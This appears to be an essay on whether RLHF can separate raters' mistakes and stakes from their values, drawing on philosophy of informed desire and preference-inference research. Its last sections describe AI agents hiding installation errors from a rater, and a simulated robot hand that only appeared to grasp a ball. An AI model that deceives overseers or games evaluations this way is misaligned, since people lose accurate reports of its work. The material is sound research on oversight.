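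This would give many minorities, including the drag performers whose jokes outsiders misread, a chatbot that interprets their speech correctly. It would do less for outsiders whom a community dislikes. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an extremist network could tell its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and they see no single answer to whether the company providing the base model should stop it. They also stress that appropriate behavior is not necessarily good, since slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate. Their theory explains how people with different values live together, but a developer still needs another standard to judge a community's norms.

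They also propose that developers treat raters like jurors, who apply rules they have been given, rather than like voters, who express their own wishes. A rater with a clear rubric on health claims would have to mark B as false, regardless of what the rater hoped to sell. This is close to the first job in Coyne's account, applying the developer's standards. But the comparison is awkward for anyone who wants to count every label, because courts dismiss jurors who have a stake in the case.

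### Written rules and stated axioms

Some developers already write their standards down. Edelman and colleagues classify OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI as "values-as-text" because both express values in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes principles, then uses feedback from an AI model to train the chatbot to follow them. In that step, the standard comes from the written principles instead of the raters' preferences, and a user's wishes count as far as the principles allow.

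This avoids the seller's vote, but the outcome then depends entirely on the wording and how the AI model interprets it. Edelman and colleagues object that vague principles fail in new situations, so developers have to keep patching them. One example is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming slurs. They prefer more structured descriptions of values, though they concede that few working examples exist.

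The public also has to trust the author. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI is aligned with human values, and that nobody had independently evaluated the approach.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, make a more mathematical argument for stating standards in advance. They describe alignment as changing a model's parameters θ with an eye to the distance between the model and a target ω, for example by minimizing

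‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖

Here f and g express the model and the target in comparable terms. Alignment is empirical if ω is observed human behavior, such as labels, and prescriptive if ω comes from axioms that people chose beforehand. A developer can bring the distance to zero and still have the wrong target. More data will not help if the raters differ from the people the model will serve, if certain kinds of people decline to take part, or if raters tend to pick whichever answer they see first. The model's earlier answers may also influence what raters like, which would change the target.

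Rodemann and colleagues' main example of an axiom is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People generally agree with this rule but often break it when they face many options. Rodemann and colleagues describe a method that automatically records the choice of A over C after the first two answers, which makes contradictions impossible. However, a rater who picked B over C by mistake may then have two wrong labels.

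In a small case study, Rodemann and colleagues compared two ways for GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to choose its next words. The first produced text that was statistically closer to human writing (87 against 83), while the second did better on a stated standard of coherence and variety (90 against 82). Human evaluators preferred the second for coherence (66% to 34%) and fluency (59% to 41%). Rodemann and colleagues take this as support for prescriptive standards. But they used human preferences to decide which method was better, so the study shows that imitating human text is a poor way to please readers, not that a developer should distrust readers' preferences.

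Axioms like transitivity also don't correct for ill will, because a rater who always ranks the cruelest answer first and the kindest last is perfectly consistent.

### What raw labels still control

Requiring only accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness leaves the same gap. In the earlier comparison between two equally accurate answers, one of which mocks a group, the mocking answer may also be honest, competent and legal. Kazeev and Phan say that a model should not reproduce a population's misogyny. Yet their test leaves a value open to local preference if no external benchmark shows it to be wrong and acting on it breaks none of the four requirements. A joke that makes no factual claim seems to pass. They allow separate safety limits on answers that are harmful but legal, so a developer could add a rule against mockery. The developer would then need a definition of mockery that covers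 contempt but not the drag performers.

The vitamin sellers could adapt too. Suppose 70 of 100 raters sell the vitamin, and the floor has removed the false answer B. A new answer correctly states that trials found no benefit, then describes satisfied customers for three paragraphs. All 70 sellers prefer it to the plain answer A, and the other 30 raters prefer A. The reward difference is again 0.85, now in favor of an answer that contains no false sentences.

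Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty rules out answers that are strategically incomplete or that mislead readers about how confident to be, so a good checker might reject the three paragraphs. But someone has to do the checking, and Kazeev and Phan note that raters without expertise tend to go by fluency, confidence and length, all of which the new answer has. A developer could keep tightening the rules about emphasis until the sellers had no influence, but then the other 30 raters would have none either.

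## Is there one answer to what an informed rater would judge?

Instead of tightening the rules further, a developer might go back to estimating what each seller would pick with accurate beliefs and nothing to gain. But there may be no single answer to estimate, because a rater might reach different verdicts depending on how they learned the facts. Even if there is a single verdict, the informed version of the rater might be so unlike the actual rater that the actual rater has no reason to accept it. In the 1990s, philosophers raised both objections to theories that define a person's good as what that person would want with full information.

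### Too many informed selves

Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) set out his four objections in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. But Sobel still thought in 2009 that informed desires gave the most plausible account of well-being.

People's outlooks change, so a person has many informed selves, one for each time of life, and these may give conflicting advice. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of someone who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry, and prefer being married if they stay single. Choosing the informed self from one date looks arbitrary. Combining them all requires a rule for weighing one self's wishes against another's, and anyone who claims that they all agree needs an argument for it.

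Sobel also held that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as they otherwise would have. Sobel later gave the example that someone who has had several kisses can't experience the next as a person who has never kissed anyone would. An advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so the advisor could misjudge lives they had led.

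The process might also drive the advisor mad. A theorist could require that the advisor stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them would go mad too.

Sobel's remaining objection is that an advisor who had known a nearly perfect existence might think the ordinary person better off dead, just as people might think they would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage. The advice would reflect the contrast with the advisor's own condition rather than how good the ordinary life is.

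Don Loeb largely agreed with Sobel but raised more practical problems. Learning everything relevant could take lifetimes, and judgments about what is good might keep changing as new information came in. A theorist could limit the information to the science of the person's own day, but Loeb thought this would make a person's good depend too much on when they happened to live.

### Whether the informed self speaks for the person

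Connie Rosati argued that a person might have no reason to follow their informed self. Norlin (1995), reviewing her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The informed self must empathize with the friends to grasp the discomfort this causes. If the actual person lacks empathy, the informed self's concern may not move them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them craves it.

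Rosati also doubted that such an advisor could exist. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different personality from fully appreciating a life of "resolute obtuseness". An advisor who could take on either personality would have none of their own from which to prefer one life over the other. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this advisor is hard to imagine.

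Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, traces how theorists arrive at such a strange figure. They begin by correcting a person's false beliefs and supplying missing facts. But some things, such as opera, may appeal to people only after they have tried them, and others only after training, so theorists add experience and training. Finally, they change the person's temperament, because someone too impatient to enjoy being a parent might enjoy it if they were more patient.

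At that point the theorist has to say which temperament is correct. The same person might want a life of meditation after becoming more spiritual, or an M.B.A. after becoming more worldly. Theorists can test a belief by asking whether it is true, but they have no similar test for a personality.

Noggle blames a mistaken comparison between well-being and truth. Truth is the same for everyone, but what makes someone well off can differ from person to person. This distinction helps the developer in the vitamin case, because the accuracy of a health claim is a question about truth. The developer can just correct the rater's belief about the trials, without asking what the rater would want with a better character.

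In his own theory, Noggle distinguishes the central concerns that make someone the person they are from more peripheral ones. A developer could correct only a rater's peripheral concerns. That would protect a rater's deep commitment to honesty, but it would also protect contempt in a rater for whom it is a central concern.

Others have tried to bring the informed self closer to the actual one. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates them. A tactless person who wishes to be kinder then has a reason of their own to listen to a kinder advisor. Shemmer limits the advice to what the informed self could reasonably want, given the information it could reliably convey to the actual person. This limit would rule out a corrected verdict that depended on insights nobody could explain to the rater.

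### Enoch's question

Enoch's comparison with the watch was part of a dilemma for people who think attitudes make things good. Their theory gives them a natural reason to use the attitudes people actually have, but those lead to plainly wrong results. Informed attitudes give better results, but using them invites the watch objection. Enoch allows that these theorists could justify the correction more easily if they openly proposed to revise ordinary ideas about value.

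Besides offering the ice cream test, Sobel argues that if someone would stop wanting a thing on learning what it is really like, they wanted an imagined version of it. Informed desires respond to the real thing, so he concludes that a person who cares about getting what they want has a reason to prefer them. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

A developer can easily answer Enoch when the rater is judging accuracy. Whether the vitamin works does not depend on what any rater thinks, so the developer corrects the rater to get a more accurate judgment, just as people replace a watch's battery to get the right time. Enoch is harder to answer when raters choose between a blunt and a gentle answer, since there may be no independent fact about which is better. Sobel's argument applies in that case, because a rater may not know how each answer would feel to the person who receives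 it.

### Using informed selves as a tool

Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that someone can use informed selves to find out what is good without defining the good by them. A definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, but a tool only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. A strange case that refutes the definition may therefore not matter to someone using the tool.

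They had in mind coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a way to choose goals for a superintelligent machine. Programmers who wrote a list of goals could easily leave out something important. He wanted an initial AI to predict what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wished to be. This prediction is the extrapolation, and "coherent" means that the AI relies only on wishes that converge and fit together. The AI would carry out the extrapolation once, and people would give the resulting goals to a more powerful machine.

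In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky explains that he was looking for something a computer could at least approximate. Telling a chess program to make wise moves does not help it, but a rule for recognizing a win does, even if the program can't search every possible game. For human wishes, he suggests that an AI build a model that predicts a person's decisions, replace the person's beliefs in the model with more accurate ones, and run the model again. The original model predicts that the person will drink the bleach, while the corrected one predicts that they will choose water.

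The same procedure works on a simple model of the honest vitamin seller. Suppose the seller values a working vitamin at 10 units of benefit to the customer, counts its price as a cost of 2, and thinks it has an 80% chance of working:

0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6

The total is positive, so the seller picks B. Now replace 80% with 5% and leave the seller's values alone:

0.05 × 10 − 2 = −1.5

The seller switches to A. But if the seller also values a commission at 3 units, the total rises to +1.5 and the seller still picks B. The developer would have to remove the commission too to get the idealized judgment. The procedure also assumes that the developer can tell beliefs from values inside the model, which is a separate problem.

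Yudkowsky also replies to Sobel that a computer model of a person's values can examine many possible lives without forgetting any of them. He doubts that living a life always improves one's judgment of it, since a heroin addict may think heroin is an excellent idea. He attributes the advisor's view that the ordinary person would be better off dead to the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to one's current situation. That habit already makes people's choices inconsistent, so he thinks an AI would have to correct for it anyway. He admits that he does not know how a model could properly value conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

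To deal with conflicts among a person's selves, Muehlhauser and Williamson adapt an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate versions of the person that started from different times and developed along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament, where they would vote and trade concessions. This would combine many views, and because each member has lived only one life, none would need amnesia between lives.

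Someone still has to choose the parliament's members. If most possible paths led to madness, choosing at random would produce a mad parliament. No member could compare every life from experience, and they might still think ordinary lives are not worth living. One commenter on the essay asks why voting should settle conflicts within a person when few philosophers think it settles conflicts between people.

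Calling the idealized judgment a tool creates another problem for a developer. Someone can use an imperfect thermometer because there is a temperature for it to measure. Similarly, informed verdicts about a health claim can be checked against the vitamin trials, but a developer who trains on informed verdicts about tone may have nothing else to check them against. If the verdicts conflict, the developer still has to choose a number to train on.

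### What survives for a small question

Most of these objections are much weaker when the rater only has to compare two answers about a vitamin. Mark Murphy, who defends a theory based on actual desires, noted that Sobel and Rosati were attacking a requirement of full information, and that their objections might not apply to a theory that requires less. Norlin says much the same about Rosati. The rater needs the trial results and enough statistics to understand them. Learning these doesn't require living another life, and an hour of reading is unlikely to change the rater's personality.

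The developer can also manage Loeb's worry about dates by using the best evidence available and comparing the answers again when new trials come out. An expert who looks down on both answers, as Sobel's advisor looks down on ordinary lives, can still say which is better.

Rosati's complaint about authority is also weaker here, because she was concerned with what is good for the person whose informed self gives the advice, while a rater compares answers for strangers. If the corrected verdict is right for the user, it hardly matters whether the rater would feel moved by it. It does matter when the developer asks raters to speak for the public, because a corrected verdict would then attribute to them an opinion they might reject.

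A smaller version of the first-kiss problem arises when a rater has to judge which of two explanations is clearer to someone who knows nothing about the subject. After reading one, the rater already knows something. The other may then seem clearer because the first introduced the ideas, or tedious because it repeats them. The developer can have different raters read the explanations in different orders, but each rater will still read only one of them as a newcomer.

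Some knowledge also comes only from experience, such as what a rater learns by nursing a dying relative. A developer can describe the experience to other raters, but can't be sure the description would lead them to the same verdict as the experience itself.

### The same facts in a different order

Suppose a patient asks how long they have to live, and a rater compares a blunt answer with a gentle one. Both answers are accurate. The rater learns two facts: most patients say beforehand that they would want to know plainly, and many patients who heard the news plainly slept badly for weeks. (These facts and the numbers below are hypothetical.)

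A rater who first reads what patients say they want may see the choice as a matter of what patients are entitled to know. They then see the lost sleep as a harm that patients were willing to accept, and pick the blunt answer. If the same rater first reads about the lost sleep, they may see the choice as a matter of not hurting a dying person. They then treat what patients said beforehand as a guess made without knowing how the news would feel, and pick the gentle answer.

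In both cases the rater ends up knowing both facts, makes no mistake in reasoning and has no stake in the result. Rereading the facts does not change their mind. So the question of what this rater would judge if accurate and impartial has two answers.

Suppose that, of 100 raters, 20 would pick the blunt answer in either order and 20 would pick the gentle answer in either order. The other 60 follow whichever fact they read first. If everyone first reads what patients say they want, 80 raters pick the blunt answer, and the reward difference in its favor is

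d = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

With the facts reversed, d is −1.39. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength λ is 0.1, a fully trained chatbot is about a million times as likely to give the blunt answer as the gentle one in the first case, and the reverse in the second.

The developer could show each order to half the raters, which would give a 50–50 split and a reward difference of zero. This treats the two answers fairly, but 100 raters with firm, evenly divided opinions would produce the same number. It also averages only over the orders that the developer tried, and ten facts can appear in more than 3.6 million orders.

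*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that makes such effects plausible. The wording and order of survey questions can change people's answers, and people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A rater who forms a tentative view after the first fact might grow attached to it in the same way. The research does not show how many informed raters would switch when comparing a chatbot's answers.

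The order in which a rater learns the facts is less likely to change their verdict in the vitamin case. Suppose the two facts are that trials found no benefit and that many customers say they feel better. A rater who reads the testimonials first may favor B, but should change their mind if they understand why trials are better evidence. People agree more about how to weigh trials against testimonials than about how to weigh candor against distress.

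### When informed raters still disagree

Different raters can also reach different informed verdicts, even if each would reach only one. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, studies imaginary advisors who are rational, well informed and impartial, which are nearly the same qualities the idealized judgment requires.

The philosopher Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would want the same things. On his view, a desire is justified only if other people could see the justification. If two people had the same information and reasoned equally well but wanted different things, each would have to admit that their own reasons did not convince the other.

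Adler replies that this argument fails if people may appeal to their own values. One person may prefer Renaissance painting because it fits values they have held since childhood, while another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. They can understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Impartiality need not resolve such disagreements either. Adler imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favors much higher income taxes because equality fits her deepest values, even if those taxes substantially reduce total well-being.

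This kind of disagreement is a smaller problem for the idealized judgment than order dependence is, because each rater has a verdict and the reward model can fit the share of raters on each side. But the developer still has to combine the verdicts into one ranking of answers.

Adler shows how difficult this can be. He requires a ranking that respects agreement among the advisors, gives each advisor equal weight, and compares any two options using only the advisors' views of those two. The ranking may leave some pairs of options unranked but may not contradict itself. He proves that if there are more than two options and the advisors could hold any combination of rankings, only one rule meets these conditions: one option is at least as good as another if and only if every advisor thinks so. If 99 advisors prefer the blunt answer and one prefers the gentle answer, the rule leaves the two unranked.

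With exactly two options, majority vote also meets the conditions, so a single comparison causes no trouble. But a reward model scores all answers on one scale. Suppose three informed raters compare a blunt answer, a gentle answer and a brief one:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Blunt | Gentle | Brief |
| Second | Gentle | Brief | Blunt |
| Third | Brief | Blunt | Gentle |

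Two of the three raters prefer blunt to gentle, two prefer gentle to brief, and two prefer brief to blunt. To match these votes, the reward model would have to score blunt above gentle, gentle above brief, and brief above blunt, each by ln 2, or about 0.69. No set of rewards can do this, because the three differences must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, although two-thirds of the raters agree on each one.

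A narrower range of opinion can prevent inconsistent majority rankings. Suppose the answers run from very blunt to very gentle, and each rater has a favorite point on that range and likes an answer less the further it is from that point. Majority votes among an odd number of raters then always produce a consistent ranking. On some questions, informed people would hardly differ. Adler doubts, for instance, that any ideal advisor would prefer an option in which more babies suffer torture.

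He gives every advisor equal weight because, on the theory he is examining, their preferences make one option better than another. He notes that equal weight would not follow if the preferences were only evidence of which option is better, since some advisors might have special expertise. A developer who treats informed verdicts as evidence could therefore trust pharmacologists more than other raters about the vitamin, though it is less obvious who the experts on bluntness would be.

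### Ratings with no settled view behind them

Correcting a rater's verdict assumes that the rater has a view to correct. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes, which are ratings people give without having any view, and from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot. Other ratings reflect confusion about the task.

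PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, contained 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Both percentages can be right if a few consistent raters supplied many of the pairs.

Forty-four of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as task confusion and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

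The explanations for the measured score changes are interpretations. A change from 10 to 100 could mean that the rater had no view, misread the scale or was comparing the greeting with other answers. The 44 pairs were selected because they were inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes among them do not show that 57% of all ratings have no view behind them.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to mean the same thing in different words. Across 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In one pair, both prompts were requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated them 100 and 0. But the second request asks how to maximize power output, and a rater could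 have taken it for an engineering question.

These studies used scores, so they do not show how often a rater's choice between two answers would change. A rater might give A and B scores of 80 and 60 one day and 50 and 30 the next, but would choose A both times. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent ratings improves a reward model.

Their argument still matters for the idealized judgment. If a rater has no view about which of two greetings is better, more information may create a view instead of correcting one. They accept that a developer may be able to use the variation in constructed preferences. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. But treating the variation as a weak preference is reasonable only if the rater weighs relevant considerations differently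 each time, rather than just reacting to wording or order.

A constructed view need not be arbitrary either. A rater who has never thought about the vitamin has to form an opinion while reading the trial reports. If any sensible way of forming it would lead to the same opinion, it matters little that they did not have it beforehand.

### How to test for convergence

A developer could test this by randomly dividing raters into groups and giving each group the same facts in a different order. Different people should write the summaries, so that one writer's emphasis does not influence every rater. If opinion is evenly split and each of two groups has 400 raters, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3.5 percentage points, so the 60-point gap in the prognosis example would be obvious.

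The developer could then add more facts and see whether the shares stop changing. Asking the same raters again a month later would show whether their verdicts last. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking ordinary ratings in similar ways, by repeating questions, using equivalent wordings and varying the presentation order. They suggest trying these checks on a small subset first to save money.

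Similar shares in every group would be good evidence that the reward model has a stable number to learn. They would not prove that each rater has only one informed verdict, because the order of the facts could push some raters toward the blunt answer and equally many toward the gentle one. To test for this, the developer would have to give the same rater many similar comparisons with the facts in different orders.

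Consistent raters may also be interpreting the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may do so consistently. Interviewing the raters could reveal this, but asking them the same question again would not. None of these checks would catch an error that appeared in every summary, or contempt that all the raters brought to the task.

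If the groups still disagree after reading everything, the developer should record the range of results for that comparison. In the prognosis example the reward difference runs from −1.39 to +1.39, and any single number within that range reflects the developer's choice of how to present the facts.

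## Can an algorithm tell a rater's mistakes from the rater's values?

Even if informed raters would agree on a verdict, a developer who has only their ordinary labels still has to infer it. Collecting more labels helps only if the labels contain enough information to determine that verdict. Statisticians call this the problem of identification. A quantity is identified if enough data would rule out every value but one.

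### Two explanations for one number

When 70 of 100 raters choose the false assurance, B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward difference of 0.85. This is also the log-odds of choosing B, the logarithm of 70/30. A developer could try to divide it into parts:

d = v + b + s

Here v is how much more the raters would value B than A with accurate beliefs and no stake, b is the effect of their false beliefs, and s is the effect of their stake. Positive numbers favor B. A developer could add a term for ill will in the same way. (The equation treats the raters as alike. In a mixed pool, each rater would need separate numbers.)

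Perhaps the raters value B by 0.85 and have no bias. Or perhaps they value A by 1, while false beliefs and stakes together push them toward B by 1.85:

0.85 + 0 = 0.85

−1 + 1.85 = 0.85

Both explanations predict that 70% of raters will choose B, so a million more labels would not help decide between them. But the two explanations lead to opposite chatbots. Suppose a developer trains on v, the two answers start out equally likely, and the penalty strength λ is 0.1. A fully trained chatbot then favors B by about 4,800 to 1 if the raters are unbiased, but favors A by about 22,000 to 1 if they value A more than B by 1.

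The developer needs another kind of observation. Suppose the same raters compare two answers about a mineral supplement that none of them sells, and 40% choose the false assurance. The log-odds are about −0.4. Because the raters have no stake in the mineral, this number is v + b, and the difference of 1.25 from the vitamin comparison must come from their stake in the vitamin. The subtraction assumes that the raters' values and false beliefs have the same effect on both questions. If the raters had read more about minerals than about vitamins, the developer would wrongly attribute part of the effect of their ignorance about vitamins to their stake.

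Asking raters what they believe can help to separate b from v. Suppose a different group, with no stake in any supplement, puts the chance that one product works at 80%, and 70% of them choose the answer that recommends it. They put the chance for a second product at 30%, and 34% choose the recommendation. The log-odds of choosing the recommendation fall by about 1.5 as the believed chance falls by 50 percentage points. If the relationship is linear, then at the 5% chance that the trials support, the log-odds would be about −1.4, and 20% would still choose the recommendation.

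This calculation works only if raters report their beliefs honestly, the straight line continues below 30%, and raters care equally about whether each product works. It also needs the second product, because a rater's reported belief of 80% doesn't alone show how much that belief affected the label. The effect depends on how much the rater cares whether the product works.

### Inferring beliefs and wants together

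A computer can do this kind of reasoning with many unknowns at once. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulated a person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The unknowns are how much the walker likes each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how impatient they are, and how prone they are to random errors. The program starts with many possible combinations of these traits and gives more weight to those that would make the observed walk likely.

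In one example, the walker takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. The walker may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or may have wanted the cafe all along and taken the long route to avoid a tempting donut store. The program keeps both possibilities. The walk suggests a strong liking for noodles if the walker was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if the walker knew it was closed.

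Evans and colleagues also gave the program three trips in which a walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program calculated a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, since someone who likes the cafe more can still give in to nearby donuts. Counting choices alone would have favored donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the cafe, but the margin of error was seven points, so an even split would also fit.

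The study shows that a program can use people's flawed choices to draw sensible conclusions about what they want, if its designers specify the possible flaws in advance. It doesn't show that the conclusions are true, because they were compared only with other people's guesses. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard of comparison is a priority for later work.

The starting weights also matter more than usual when the data cannot separate the explanations. Suppose a developer applies this method to the vitamin labels and combines b and s into one bias term. If the developer initially assumes that v and the bias have bell-shaped distributions centered on zero with equal variance, the best estimate assigns half of the 0.85 to each, so v is about 0.43. If the developer instead assumes that the bias has three times the variance of v, the estimate of v falls to 0.21. To conclude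 that raters value A, the developer would have to expect a bias toward B from the start. With an expected bias of 1.85 and equal variances, the same labels give an estimate of −0.5 for v.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether this would work for inferring what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

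Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because some possible planner (the process that chooses actions given a reward function) ignores the reward function and produces the observed behavior anyway. A rater who picks B over A might therefore value B, value A, or value nothing.

Most of these explanations are absurd, and one might expect them to be complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. They show that three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

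- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

They also show that reversing both the wants and the planner in any explanation produces another explanation of about the same complexity. The standard RLHF model has this symmetry too. It multiplies the reward difference by a rationality parameter, so a difference of +0.85 with a parameter of 1 predicts the same labels as a difference of −0.85 with a parameter of −1. Under the second reading, the raters value A more but tend to pick the answer they value less. Developers rule this out by requiring the parameter to be positive, which is a reasonable assumption but not one they learned from the labels.

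These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation a sensible person would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones. One reason is that a full account of a person's biases would have to contain many details. For example, people offer different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are biased.

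A poker hand illustrates the problem. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if he has the one hand that beats it. She calls. She may want Bob's money and call because she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. She acts sensibly in both cases, though she wants opposite things. Someone could learn more by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her behavior there already involves many assumptions about people.

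Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. One example is the assumption that a seller's values are the same for vitamins and minerals. The theorem does not imply that such assumptions are false or hard to find, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number would be enough. Given the theorem, though, a developer who claims to have separated mistakes from values should say which assumptions they relied on.

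A later paper, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), assumes that a person starts out acting badly and improves with practice. In one version, the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero. In another, the person's behavior settles into a pattern that favors better options, with some randomness. The paper proves that certain methods can recover such a person's preferences and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The assumption could fit a rater who gets better at checking code because failed tests reveal the errors. It fits the vitamin seller less well, because sellers rarely find out whether a customer's health improved but do find out whether the customer bought the vitamin, so practice may make them better at selling.

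### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also be wrong because they can't see all the evidence. AI agents now do long tasks in the background, and a rater may see only a summary or log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues analyze what RLHF learns in this situation. They assume the rater sees an observation, forms a belief about what the model probably did, and prefers the observation with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the label as if the rater had seen everything, so it rewards behavior that looks good to the rater.

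Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the behavior that would really be best. In deceptive inflation, the model looks better because it makes the rater overestimate its work by more. In overjustification, the model makes the rater underestimate its work by less, but does worse work to achieve this. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a weekly one-hour meeting explaining last week's work to an advisor. The advisor learns more about that work, but 15 minutes would have been enough, and the rest of the hour could have gone to planning.

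Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. The rater sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try. The rater's expected value is

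0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2

That beats −5, so the labels reward hiding the error, which is actually the worst outcome.

A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a quiet, successful installation is worth 6, and a successful one with a long, tedious log is worth 4. If the rater thinks that an empty log has only a 10% chance of meaning success and otherwise means that the agent did nothing, the quiet installation looks like 0.6. The labels reward the tedious log. (These values are invented, but the agent's options are the ones in the paper.)

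Lang and colleagues prove that the behavior RLHF favors must show at least one of these faults if it differs from the behavior the true objective favors and the same events always look the same to the rater. The theorem covers the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a rater whose choices follow the standard formula. It doesn't establish how large the fault will be.

A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could infer the rater's values more accurately, but might still get them wrong. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, and the rater considers the two cases equally likely. The developer can then learn only the average value of the two outcomes from the labels. If the average is 6, the values could be 6 and 6, or 12 for the installation with errors hidden and 0 for the other. A developer who inferred 12 and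 0 would train the agent to hide errors. More labels would not help, because both outcomes produce the same log.

Lang and colleagues show that once the rater's beliefs are known, only this kind of ambiguity remains, apart from a constant added to every score. It consists of changes to the values of outcomes that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. In some settings no such changes are possible, so the labels determine the objective. In those settings, small errors in the developer's account of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

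The paper tests both methods on four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong behavior. Taking the rater's beliefs into account produced the best behavior in three of them. The paper attributes one of the three to luck, because its theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. The raters were also simulated, so the program had their exact beliefs, which no developer has for real people.

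### Modeling what the rater thought the model did

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the approach more practical. People don't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log. They are more likely to think in terms of features, such as whether some code is simple or has a security hole. Lang and Forré therefore assume that a rater has a value for each feature and scores an output by adding up the values of the features the rater believes it has.

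In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If a developer knows that a rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is good evidence that the rater values grasping, and the developer can then reward actual grasping.

The method can fail if a rater never notices an important feature. Suppose a reviewer looks at several pieces of code and misses the only security hole. The reviewer's scores then contain no information about how bad a security hole is, and a reward model that adds reward for security holes would fit them perfectly.

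Suppose the reviewer also rates a second piece of code with the same features, including a security hole, but this time notices the hole. The reviewer gives this code −6, having given the code with the missed hole 4. The two pieces seemed the same to the reviewer except for the hole, so the reviewer must value a hole at −10. If the developer knows what the reviewer saw in each case, the developer can correct the earlier score from 4 to −6.

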